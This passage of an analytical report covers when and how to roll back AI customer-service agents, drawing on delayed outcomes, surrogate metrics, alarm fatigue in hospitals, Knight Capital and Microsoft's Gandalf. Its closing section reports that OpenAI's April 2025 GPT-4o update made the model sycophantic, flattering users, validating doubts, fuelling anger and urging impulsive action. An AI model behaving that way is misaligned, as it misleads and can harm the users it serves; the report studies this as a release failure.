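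Incomplete data can also make a new version look better than it is. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft's online sales records mark every purchase as "not fraud" until a chargeback arrives, so the most recent weeks always appear to have the least fraud. If the retailer's new version has been live for two weeks, a fair comparison counts only chargebacks that arrived within two weeks of the conversation, for both versions.

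Some errors never produce a chargeback, however long the retailer waits. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes late outcomes from selective ones. An estimate is merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to the decision and to whether it was right, but it is biased if the decision affects which outcomes become known. Chargebacks, like complaints, miss refunds that customers weren't due, so a version of the agent that refunded everyone would have a very low chargeback rate. Grading a random sample catches these refunds too.

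### What grading can detect in four days

Suppose the version with the 6% error rate passes its canary and takes over all 10,000 conversations a day. It makes 200 more wrong decisions a day than the old version. If chargebacks take 45 days to reach the retailer's reports (a month for the customer to act and two weeks for processing), the agent will have made 9,000 extra wrong decisions by the time the first ones arrive.

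An employee who grades a random sample can find the fault much sooner. The retailer already knows the old rate, p₀, so it needs a sample from the new version only:

n = [a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With a test at the 5% level and 80% power, a is 1.96 and b is 0.84, as before. If the original rate is known to be 4%, detecting a rise to 6% takes about 850 conversations (n). Comparing two versions whose rates are both unknown would take about 1,860 conversations from each.

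| Conversations graded per day | Work per day, at three minutes each | Days until detection | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chargebacks only) | None | 45 | 9,000 |
| 50 | 2.5 hours | 17 | 3,400 |
| 100 | 5 hours | 8.5 | 1,700 |
| 200 | 10 hours | 4.25 | 850 |
| 400 | 20 hours | About 2 | 425 |

The table assumes a single test once the sample is complete. A retailer that wants to check every day can use the sequential bet described earlier, designed for a rate of 6%. That would take about 700 graded conversations on average, but more than 1,000 about a fifth of the time.

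The 4% baseline may also be out of date, for example at Christmas, so the retailer should keep a small share of traffic on the old version and grade some of that traffic too.

Grading can show on the same day whether a refund decision followed the policy, but not whether the customer will leave or whether the parcel on its way back contains the coat. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its true outcome the "blind period". Firms often watch for changes in the incoming data during this period, but the paper considers this method unreliable. Some changes are harmless, and fraudsters deliberately keep their transactions looking ordinary.

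### Separate clocks for fast and slow signals

The rollback system that Sadeghian and colleagues built checks for corrupted data on one schedule and calculates accuracy on a slower one, so the data checks never wait for late outcomes. The cause of a rollback also determines when the system can retrain. After a rollback for corrupted data, it can retrain once 200 inputs in a row look clean. After a rollback for poor accuracy, it waits for a fixed period, though a severe further loss of accuracy can end the wait early.

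Late answers slow the canary down too. The system counts only predictions with known answers, so each of its two canary stages has to wait for those answers. If the answers stop coming, the system rolls back and alerts someone, because it would otherwise promote a model that nobody had checked. If the retailer judged a two-stage canary by chargebacks, it would have to wait 90 days to confirm a release.

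Sadeghian and colleagues compared their system with six rival policies on the 13 data streams. The rivals were:

- doing nothing
- retraining at fixed intervals
- retraining whenever a detector reported a change
- sending alerts only
- retraining on a detector's report, but with a canary and rollback
- retraining only when the expected gain exceeded the cost

The results did not support the team's main hypothesis that its system would do better in every case. When retraining cost as much as one wrong prediction, either retraining at fixed intervals or retraining when a detector triggered it scored highest, or tied for highest, on every stream. Only four streams had a clear range of costs in which the new system beat both of these methods and doing nothing. The lowest of those ranges began where one retraining cost as much as about 41 wrong predictions.

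When retraining was cheap, removing the canary helped on 11 of the 13 streams, partly because the canary had rejected many retrained models that would have been worth using. Every rollback in this system starts from a canary, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the canary from those of rollback. Getting the correct answers without delay raised the average score on one group of streams but lowered it on another.

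The study tested predictive models with a fixed delay, not agents. The retailer can use the two clocks, but it can't tell from the study's scores whether its own canary is worth having.

### Early measures that stand in for late ones

A surrogate is an early measurement that a firm uses in place of a later outcome. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether a new version will make members cancel within six months. In its past records, 2% of members whose problem was solved in one conversation cancelled, compared with 6% of the others. If the old version solves 80% of problems in one conversation, the predicted cancellation rate is

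0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 6% = 2.8%

If the new version solves 85%, the prediction falls to 2.6%, and the retailer has that prediction within days. Statisticians call such a prediction a surrogate index, and in practice it usually combines several early measurements.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) gives two conditions for a valid surrogate index. The first, surrogacy, is that once the retailer knows the early measurements, knowing which version a member had doesn't help predict whether the member will cancel. A version that solved more problems but was rude would break this condition, because the rudeness could drive members away without changing the share of problems solved. The second, comparability, is that the early measurements predict cancellations in the new experiment as they did in the old records. This condition may fail if the records come from conversations with employees, because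 members may react differently to being let down by an agent.

The old records can also mislead because members whose problem took one conversation may have had easy problems and been content all along. In a 21-month experiment with advertising on Pandora, an internet radio service, estimates from ordinary usage records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

Early results are usually a good guide to later ones. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the gain from faster testing outweighs the lost reliability. The simplest surrogate is the early value of the measure the firm cares about, and it is often hard to improve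 on. But two months is a short time for some lagging harms, and the workshop's participants agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce.

Many of the known reversals involve quality, which is worrying for anyone running an agent. Facebook switched off some of its filters against clickbait and low-quality advertising pages for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. A change in how well an agent answers seems closer to these cases than to a new page layout, but Sigerson's group mentions chatbots only as a possible application.

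Surrogates are weakest at predicting how much harm a bad version will do, which is what a rollback decision depends on. Teams stop obviously bad experiments early, so they have few records of the long-run effects of harmful changes. A surrogate also stops working when a team starts to aim for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where activity after seven days had predicted activity after 60 days. A team could raise the seven-day figure by sending users a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay. Similarly, a refund team rewarded for solving problems in one conversation could raise its score by making it hard for customers to start a second.

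A poor reading on a surrogate metric is therefore a good reason to hold a canary at 10% and grade more conversations, but a weaker reason to revert a version that has passed every direct check.

### Keeping some customers on the old service

A firm can check a surrogate only by waiting for the real outcome in at least a few experiments. It keeps a random group of customers, often called a holdout, on the old version for months. It has to assign versions by customer rather than by conversation, because if a customer has dealt with both versions, the firm can't tell which one made her cancel.

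Suppose 10% of members on the old version cancel within six months, and the new version raises this to 11%. If the retailer keeps 5% of its members on the old version, it needs about 7,500 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If this group has 500 conversations a day, each with a different member, the retailer can enrol enough members in 15 days, but it then has to wait six months to see how many cancel.

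A result that late is little help in deciding on a rollback. By then the retailer may have released ten more versions, so the holdout compares the old version with the whole series. If members on the newer versions cancel more often, the team knows something went wrong but not which version to restore. The result is more useful for correcting the surrogates and thresholds the retailer applies to its next release.

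Holdouts also cost money because engineers have to maintain the old version, and if the new one is better, the 5% of customers in the holdout go without it. Many firms therefore reserve long holdouts for their biggest changes, which makes the results a poor guide to the effects of ordinary changes.

A firm can also test whether it should have the agent at all by keeping a holdout of customers who are served by employees. If the retailer sent a random 2% of customers to employees, those employees would handle 200 conversations a day. The retailer could then compare cancellations and chargebacks between the two groups. It would also keep some employees in practice for when it has to pause the agent.

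### Klarna's return to human agents

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced results from the first month of its AI customer-service assistant. According to the press release in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customer satisfaction matched that of human agents, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers resolved their errands in under two minutes, down from 11.

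One month is too short to include most lagging harms, and it may be too short even for repeat inquiries. A customer who wrote on the 28th day had only two or three days to write again before the month ended. If repeat inquiries arrived evenly over the 30 days after a conversation, a count that stopped at the end of the first month would miss about half of them. If a firm compared that count with complete figures for human agents, an assistant that was no better would seem to have halved repeat inquiries. Nothing suggests that Klarna made this mistake, but its published claim omits the counting period and the comparison group.

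In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company's cost-cutting had gone too far. He said that cost had been too dominant a factor and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). He wanted customers always to have the option of a human. Klarna was trying out a new group of remote employees who could log in when they wanted to work. Only two had started, but he hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna used through outside firms.

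Klarna kept expanding its AI agent as it added human service, although some readers thought it was ending its experiment with AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still "AI-first", and March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, reports that Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks within two weeks. On an earnings call that autumn, he said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna's change isn't a withdrawal in the terms used here, and none of these statements describes a return to an earlier version.

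They don't show what triggered the change either. Siemiatkowski gave no figure for the lower quality, and he was describing a period when Klarna had both outsourced more work and turned to AI. The decline could have come from the assistant, the outside firms, or the way customers passed between them. The 700 and 853 are amounts of work, so they don't show how many people lost their jobs or how many customers got the right answer.

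Klarna's later results don't show whether poor service drove customers away. Klarna (2026) reported 118 million active consumers for the last quarter of 2025, up 28% in a year, with 49% fewer employees than in 2022. A company can grow that fast while losing some customers to poor service, because most people presumably join for the credit, not the customer service. The highlights of those results include no measure of service quality. If Klarna had kept a random group of customers on human service from February 2024, it could have compared how many in each group were still customers by May 2025. None of its statements mention such a group.

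## What do false alarms and needless rollbacks cost?

A firm that acts before lagging harms appear acts on weaker evidence, so it will sometimes roll back a version with nothing wrong. Suppose the retailer's new version of its refund agent has cut wrong decisions from 4% to 3.5%, and a false alarm makes the retailer revert it. The agent then makes 50 more wrong decisions a day until engineers check the new version and release it again.

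Rolling back also restores the old version's faults. If the new version had fixed a flaw that let customers see each other's orders, reverting brings it back. Later releases have to wait, and if several then go out together, a fault in one of them is harder to trace.

Pausing the agent sends its work to employees. They already handle 40% of conversations under the old version, so a day's pause would give them the other 6,000 as well. At five minutes each, that is 500 hours of work, or $15,000 at $30 an hour.

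A false alarm also makes people slower to believe the next one. This effect is hard to measure because it appears only when someone ignores an alarm about a real fault.

### When acting on an alarm pays

Let C_false be the cost of rolling back a healthy version, and C_miss the net harm that a rollback would prevent if the version were faulty. If p is the probability that the fault is real, rolling back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Rolling back is cheaper when

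p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose each wrong decision costs the retailer $10. A needless revert that lasts five days costs $2,500 in extra wrong decisions and perhaps $1,500 in engineers' time, so C_false is $4,000. A bad version that raises wrong decisions from 4% to 6% costs $2,000 a day. If it would take 15 days to find the fault without the alarm, C_miss is $30,000. The break-even probability is 4,000 / 34,000, or about 12%.

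How likely an alarm is to be real depends partly on how many releases are bad in the first place (the base rate). Suppose 2% of releases are bad, and the alarm goes off for 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the healthy ones. Out of 1,000 releases:

| | Bad versions | Healthy versions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are real. That is still well above the break-even rate of 12%, so the retailer should revert on every alarm. The 49 needless reverts cost $196,000, and the 18 warranted ones prevent $540,000 of harm.

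The answer depends on how common and how harmful bad versions are. If better testing before release cut the share of bad versions to 0.5%, only about 8% of alarms would be real, and acting on all of them would cost more than it saved. The retailer would then need a less sensitive alarm. Acting on every alarm would also lose money if the retailer had overestimated the harm from a bad version. With a C_miss of $10,000, the break-even probability is 29%, slightly more than the 27% chance that an alarm is real.

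The cost of a rollback also depends on its form. Pausing the agent for a day costs $15,000 in staff time and prevents only $2,000 of harm from this fault, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the fault were certain to be real. Reverting to the old version is much cheaper, provided that version is sound. But a fault that showed customers' addresses to strangers could easily do enough harm in a day to justify a pause.

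### Why the same alarm suits software better than people

Software keeps reverting versions however many false alarms it has had, but people adjust their responses. In laboratory experiments, many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are real, which psychologists call probability matching. Someone who did this with the retailer's alarm would act on 27% of alarms and so leave most of the real faults running.

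The retailer could make its alarm stricter, so that it goes off for only 1% of healthy versions but also for only 60% of bad ones. About 55% of alarms would then be real. The table gives the cost of needless reverts and unstopped faults per 1,000 releases:

| Response | Sensitive alarm (90% of bad versions, 5% of healthy ones) | Strict alarm (60% of bad versions, 1% of healthy ones) |
|---|---|---|
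| Act on every alarm | $256,000 | $279,000 |
| Act as often as alarms are real | $508,000 | $423,000 |
| Ignore every alarm | $600,000 | $600,000 |

The sensitive alarm is cheaper if software does the reverting, and the strict one is cheaper if a person matches probabilities. The middle row is for a person who chooses at random which alarms to act on, and someone who read a few conversations first would do better. A firm that moves a decision between software and a person should still reconsider the limit.

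One hospital accepted that its alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would miss some cases in order to limit false alarms. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports that an earlier alert in the emergency department had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. For the replacement, the team chose a cutoff intended to avoid alert fatigue, with a target of detecting 80% of cases. The new alert detected 76% and produced fewer false positives than the team had aimed for.

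### Alarm fatigue in intensive care

Hospitals have the longest record of alarm fatigue, in which people become less sensitive to alarms after hearing too many false or unimportant ones. In 2010, a patient at a US medical center died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

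*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recounts that case and reports a study at the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers recorded every bedside monitor alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units, with 77 beds in total, throughout March 2013. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day.

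Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six dangerous heart rhythms, using the recorded heart traces and other measurements, and found that 88.8% were false. The false alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. One patient with weak electrical signals produced 45% of the alarms they judged, so the overall figure may not be typical of a ward.

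Many true alarms needed no action either. Excluding one unusual patient, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which the treatment guideline no longer advises withholding treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A firm can have the same problem when an alarm correctly detects a difference between two versions of an agent, but the difference is too small to matter.

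Poorly chosen limits caused many of the alarms. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's default limit was 130. Nobody adjusted the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A firm that follows AWS's advice to start with limits close to an agent's current performance risks the same result, unless it leaves room for ordinary variation.

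Drew's team counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working hours reacting to alarms. The evidence on deaths comes from incident reports. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function, according to ECRI, a patient-safety organization. Hospitals are known to underreport such events, and *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) cites more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years in a federal database.

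Fatigue may not explain all of these deaths. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* also points to alarms that sound alike and default settings that nobody changed. Most researchers accept that more alarms probably mean more fatigue, but *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that evidence on the size of the effect is lacking and there is no agreed way to measure fatigue. The hospital record is good evidence that people miss real alarms among false ones, but a firm can't use it to calculate how many false alarms its engineers will tolerate.

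### The sepsis alerts that Michigan paused

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused an AI system's alerts because nurses said there were too many. Hundreds of US hospitals used the system, the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. Michigan sent an alert at a score of 6. Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee overseeing such models, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had reported alerts rising to levels that "felt untenable".

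The nurses were right that alerts had risen. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

It is less clear whether more of the alerts were false. Wong's team did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and more of them may have been developing sepsis. Michigan paused the alerts because of the work they caused, without showing that the model had become less accurate.

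The model's accuracy was already poor. In a study of nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

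A rate of 12% does not by itself justify switching off an alert. It means checking about eight patients for each case of sepsis, which could be well worth doing because sepsis can kill. But C_false rises when a ward is full of very sick patients, because a needless check then takes a nurse away from someone who needs her. The break-even probability therefore rises too, even if the alerts are as accurate as before. The retailer's employees are in a similar position in the week after Christmas, when an hour spent on a false alarm leaves customers waiting for answers.

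Michigan later turned the alerts back on. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original model was sending live alerts at all four health systems in the study, including Michigan, before each switched to version 2. Michigan's data for version 2 begin in November 2024. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% of version 2's alerts were correct at Michigan and 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

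Their study recommends muting repeated alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested muting on version 2's scores at one regional health system, and the model's AUROC for predicting sepsis fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and muting hid the later alerts, closer to when they fell ill. If the retailer mutes an alarm for the rest of the day after a false one in the morning, it could likewise miss a real fault that afternoon.

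Staff can mute alerts informally by not answering them. At one major health system, they acknowledged only 13% of the original model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Probability matching would predict a figure close to the 12% of alerts that had been correct at Michigan, but the similarity could easily be a coincidence. The article attributes the low figure to workflow burden, fatigue and the model's failures.

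### Google's rules for paging engineers

A page is an alert that interrupts the engineer on call, even at night. Google's *Being On-Call* estimates that dealing with one incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause and writing a report. Google therefore allows at most two incidents per 12-hour shift and expects most shifts to have none. A false alarm takes less time than an incident, but there can still be too many to handle. If the retailer paged an engineer for each of the about 19 daily trips that the five-minute rule produces on a healthy canary, and each took half an hour to dismiss, the engineer would spend more than nine hours a day dismissing false alarms.

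Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* says every page should be urgent and require thought. If the right response is always the same, software should carry it out. Reverting is worthwhile every time the retailer's alarm goes off, so there is little reason to wake someone at 3 a.m. to do it. The software can revert the version at once, and an engineer can look for the cause in the morning.

Google also describes how the engineers responsible for Bigtable, a storage system, received so many email alerts and pages that they often missed the problems affecting users. They temporarily loosened the performance target and switched off the email alerts. This gave them time to fix the underlying problems, and Google says the service improved faster as a result. The account includes no figures.

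Some of this advice is hard to apply to agents. Google tells teams to page people for clear symptoms that users can already see, and never just because "something seems a bit weird". A slow website is a clear symptom, but a rise in wrong refunds first appears as a few odd decisions in a graded sample, which is too vague to page anyone under Google's rule. If the retailer followed the rule literally, it would learn about silent failures only from complaints. It can instead send the odd decisions to someone who grades more conversations during working hours.

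The comparison with hospitals has limits too. A nurse can often tell within seconds whether a patient is in danger, but an engineer may need an hour with the order records to decide whether refunds are wrong. The engineer also gets far fewer alarms. At the rates above, even a firm that released 1,000 agent versions a year would get only one or two release alarms a week, so engineers' distrust of the alarms is a bigger danger than exhaustion. Monitoring a live agent all day with several signals could produce many more alarms, and Microsoft's monitors already had a higher false alarm rate for generative AI services than for its other services.

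A needless rollback takes a working version of the agent away from customers, whereas a nurse who checks a patient after a false alarm loses time but leaves the treatment in place. A firm therefore can't make its agents safer just by reverting whenever it has doubts.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it did not stop a faulty trading system in time. The SEC, the US markets regulator, describes the failure in detail in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

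Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. That server still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. When orders with the flag arrived, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. It should have stopped once it had filled an order, but in 2005 engineers had moved the part that counted the filled shares without retesting the rest, so it kept buying and selling.

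Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before trading began at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the trading system and the error "Power Peg disabled". Employees generally didn't read the emails when they arrived, but this wasn't strictly alarm fatigue, because Knight had not designed them as alerts or told anyone to treat them as alarms. The SEC found that Knight could have prevented the losses by including the emails in its monitoring. Google's advice to group alerts with the same cause would also have helped, since one pager alert is much harder to overlook than 97 emails.

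After 9:30, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit either, so anyone watching had to know it already. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for this system.

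Knight's engineers tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still held Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so they began to make the same unwanted trades as the eighth server. Disconnecting the system would have stopped the trades, but Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do that.

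By the break-even formula, Knight needed little certainty to justify disconnecting its system. If a needless disconnection would have cost $5 million and a timely one could have prevented a $460 million loss, disconnecting was worthwhile once the probability of that loss was just over 1%. A position far above its limit and still growing was a good reason to stop first and investigate afterwards, even though nobody could have known the final loss at 9:31. The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

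A retailer could make a smaller version of the same mistake. Suppose a new release changes the refund tool to take amounts in cents instead of dollars, and edits the prompt to match. If an engineer reverts only the prompt, the agent will enter "40" for a $40 refund, and the customer will receive 40 cents. The retailer has to revert the prompt and the tool together.

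## When does a fixed rule decide better than the person on call?

A hard threshold connected to Knight Capital's position limit could have stopped its unwanted orders within seconds, but it would cover only the kinds of fault someone foresaw.

Software can apply a fixed rule quickly at any hour, and it makes the same decision whenever the numbers are the same. A team can also set the rule before a release, when nobody has yet announced the new version or counted on its savings. Setting it early makes it harder to argue against stopping later. A person, however, can recognise a new kind of fault, weigh conflicting signals, and use facts missing from the monitoring data.

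### Speed and consistency

The value of a faster rollback depends on the fault. Suppose an engineer takes half an hour longer than software to revert a version that handles all the retailer's traffic. If the version has doubled wrong decisions from 4% to 8%, the delay adds about eight wrong decisions, which cost $80 at $10 each. If a bug makes the agent pay every $40 refund twice, and half of the 10,000 daily conversations end in a refund, the same delay costs over $4,000. Speed is therefore a strong argument for fixed rules about payments and data leaks, but a weak one for rules about average quality, where collecting the evidence takes hours anyway.

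The delay is longest at night, when the engineer first has to wake up. Less goes wrong in the meantime if the retailer's customers are asleep too, but a retailer that sells in several time zones still has customers awake.

In a conference presentation, Netflix (2015) argued for consistent decisions. It had more than 700 services and millions of metrics, far too many for people to watch continuously, and it called human decisions about them "squishy". A decision based on someone saying a metric looks wonky is hard to repeat or evaluate.

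Two engineers who each read a few of the retailer's conversations might reach different decisions about the same version. In a small test reported in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026), two people independently accepted or rejected 60 test cases from a marketing agent. They agreed on 83%, but they would have agreed on about 74% by chance because both accepted most of the cases.

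However, applying a rule consistently helps little if its limit is wrong. The five-minute rule described earlier would revert a healthy canary about 19 times a day.

### Microsoft's Gandalf

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) is one of the fullest records of software making release decisions. It describes a system that had checked releases of infrastructure software for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for more than 18 months. Over 300 releases were under way on a typical day, and hardware and networks also failed at random, so the hard part was working out which release, if any, had caused a fault.

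Gandalf forecasts how often each type of fault should occur, based on the past 30 days, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. A fault counts against a release if the release reached the same machine shortly before the fault appeared, and in its favour if the fault appeared first. A classifier trained on past releases then decides whether the fault affects enough machines and customers to justify stopping the release. If so, the deployment software stops it automatically, and the responsible team gets a ticket with the evidence. A quick analysis takes about five minutes, and a more thorough one, which looks for faults that appear days after a release, takes about three hours.

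Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on the machines that host customers' programs. Its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 92.4%, and its recall, the share of real faults that set off an alarm, was 100%. That recall means only that no bad release caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults may have got through.

For the services that manage those machines, Li and colleagues report that Gandalf raised 39 alarms in more than 1,200 deployments. Two alarms were false, and Gandalf missed two real faults. Its precision was therefore 94.9%, as they state. It caught 37 of 39 real faults, which is a recall of about 95%. They instead report a recall of 99.8%, which is close to the share of approved deployments that were sound.

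Even so, this is far better than the retailer's hypothetical release alarm, where only 27% of alarms are real. Gandalf has much clearer evidence. A crash or a failed request is easy to recognise, whereas a wrong refund decision doesn't produce even a timeout, and Azure logs about 600 million requests a day to its management services. Gandalf missed the two faults because the evidence was vaguer. In one case the faulty component reported generic timeouts instead of specific errors, and in the other the logs were incomplete.

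The engineers who built Gandalf also evaluated it. They did not systematically compare its decisions with those of release managers, but they describe one disagreement. Gandalf stopped an update to the service that provides computing resources because a different component was failing. The team responsible for the update said from past experience that the failures were unrelated to it, and the release manager asked to bypass the stop. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage for the same reason. The team then looked more closely, found that its update was at fault, and had a fix in place by the time customers reported problems.

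Much of the rule's accuracy still came from people. Gandalf gives every type of fault the same weight unless engineers change it, for instance to give more weight to an error that nearly always indicates a bug. When Li and colleagues removed the weights that engineers had set for new faults from decisions made in early 2019, recall fell by 73.2% and precision by only 1.8%. The engineers had used their judgment in advance, when they set the weights, and the software applied those weights to each release.

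Teams also wanted different limits. Those with few engineers preferred alarms that were almost always real, while those running critical services wanted to catch every fault. When Microsoft patched millions of machines against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor security flaws, it set Gandalf to catch as many faults as possible and accepted more false alarms. This fits the break-even rule, because a missed fault would have been very damaging and there were enough engineers to check every alarm.

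### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared rules with human judgment on questions such as whether an offender will reoffend. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies predicting human health and behaviour, found that formal methods such as statistical formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, so the expert did about as well or better in more than half. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) examined 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

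Experts are generally good at collecting information and worse at combining it. The retailer could therefore have an employee grade 100 conversations, since she can spot details such as a torn seam in a customer's photo. A formula could then use her grades to decide whether to roll back the agent. If she made the decision herself, she might give too much weight to one conversation that shocked her.

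The comparison with live agents is limited because a statistical formula needs many similar cases with known outcomes, and a firm that has rolled back three versions does not have them. Its first threshold will be a guess. Applying that threshold will produce consistent decisions, but not necessarily more accurate ones than the person on call would make.

### Rare facts that the rule doesn't know

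A person should overrule a formula when they know something rare and decisive. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued for formulas in the 1950s, gave the example of a man who regularly goes to the cinema on a certain evening. A formula can predict that he will go tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

At the retailer, an alarm might go off because the canary has suddenly refused far more refunds than the control. The engineer on call knows that a colleague sent 200 test requests from ineligible accounts through the canary at noon. The rule has no exception for test requests, but they fully explain the refusals, so the engineer should cancel the revert. The team should then exclude test accounts from the count so that the rule can handle the next case without an engineer.

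People tend to find such exceptions too often. In the retailer's example, 27% of release alarms were real, and reverting paid whenever the probability of a real fault was above about 12%. An engineer therefore needs evidence strong enough to bring the probability from 27% to below 12%. In terms of odds, the calculation is

(18 / 49) ÷ (4,000 / 30,000) ≈ 2.8

The new fact has to be about three times as likely with a healthy version as with a faulty one. The test requests easily meet this standard. The observation that Mondays are always strange does not, because they are just as strange when the version is faulty. The Azure team presumably also thought its past experience was decisive.

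### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had done well on its measurements but had made some of its expert testers uneasy. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI reversed the update within days and explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

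The problem came from training, in which OpenAI rewards answers that score well on several signals, such as correctness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

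Before the launch, the evidence conflicted. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, who talked to each new model to judge its behavior, said that it "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no evaluation for it.

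OpenAI decided to launch the model because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. For two days the company watched early usage, its internal signals and users' feedback. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new faults.

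A hard threshold on the existing measurements would not have stopped this release, and one on users' ratings might have favoured it. Willison (2025) argues in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to give the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the expert testers' judgment.

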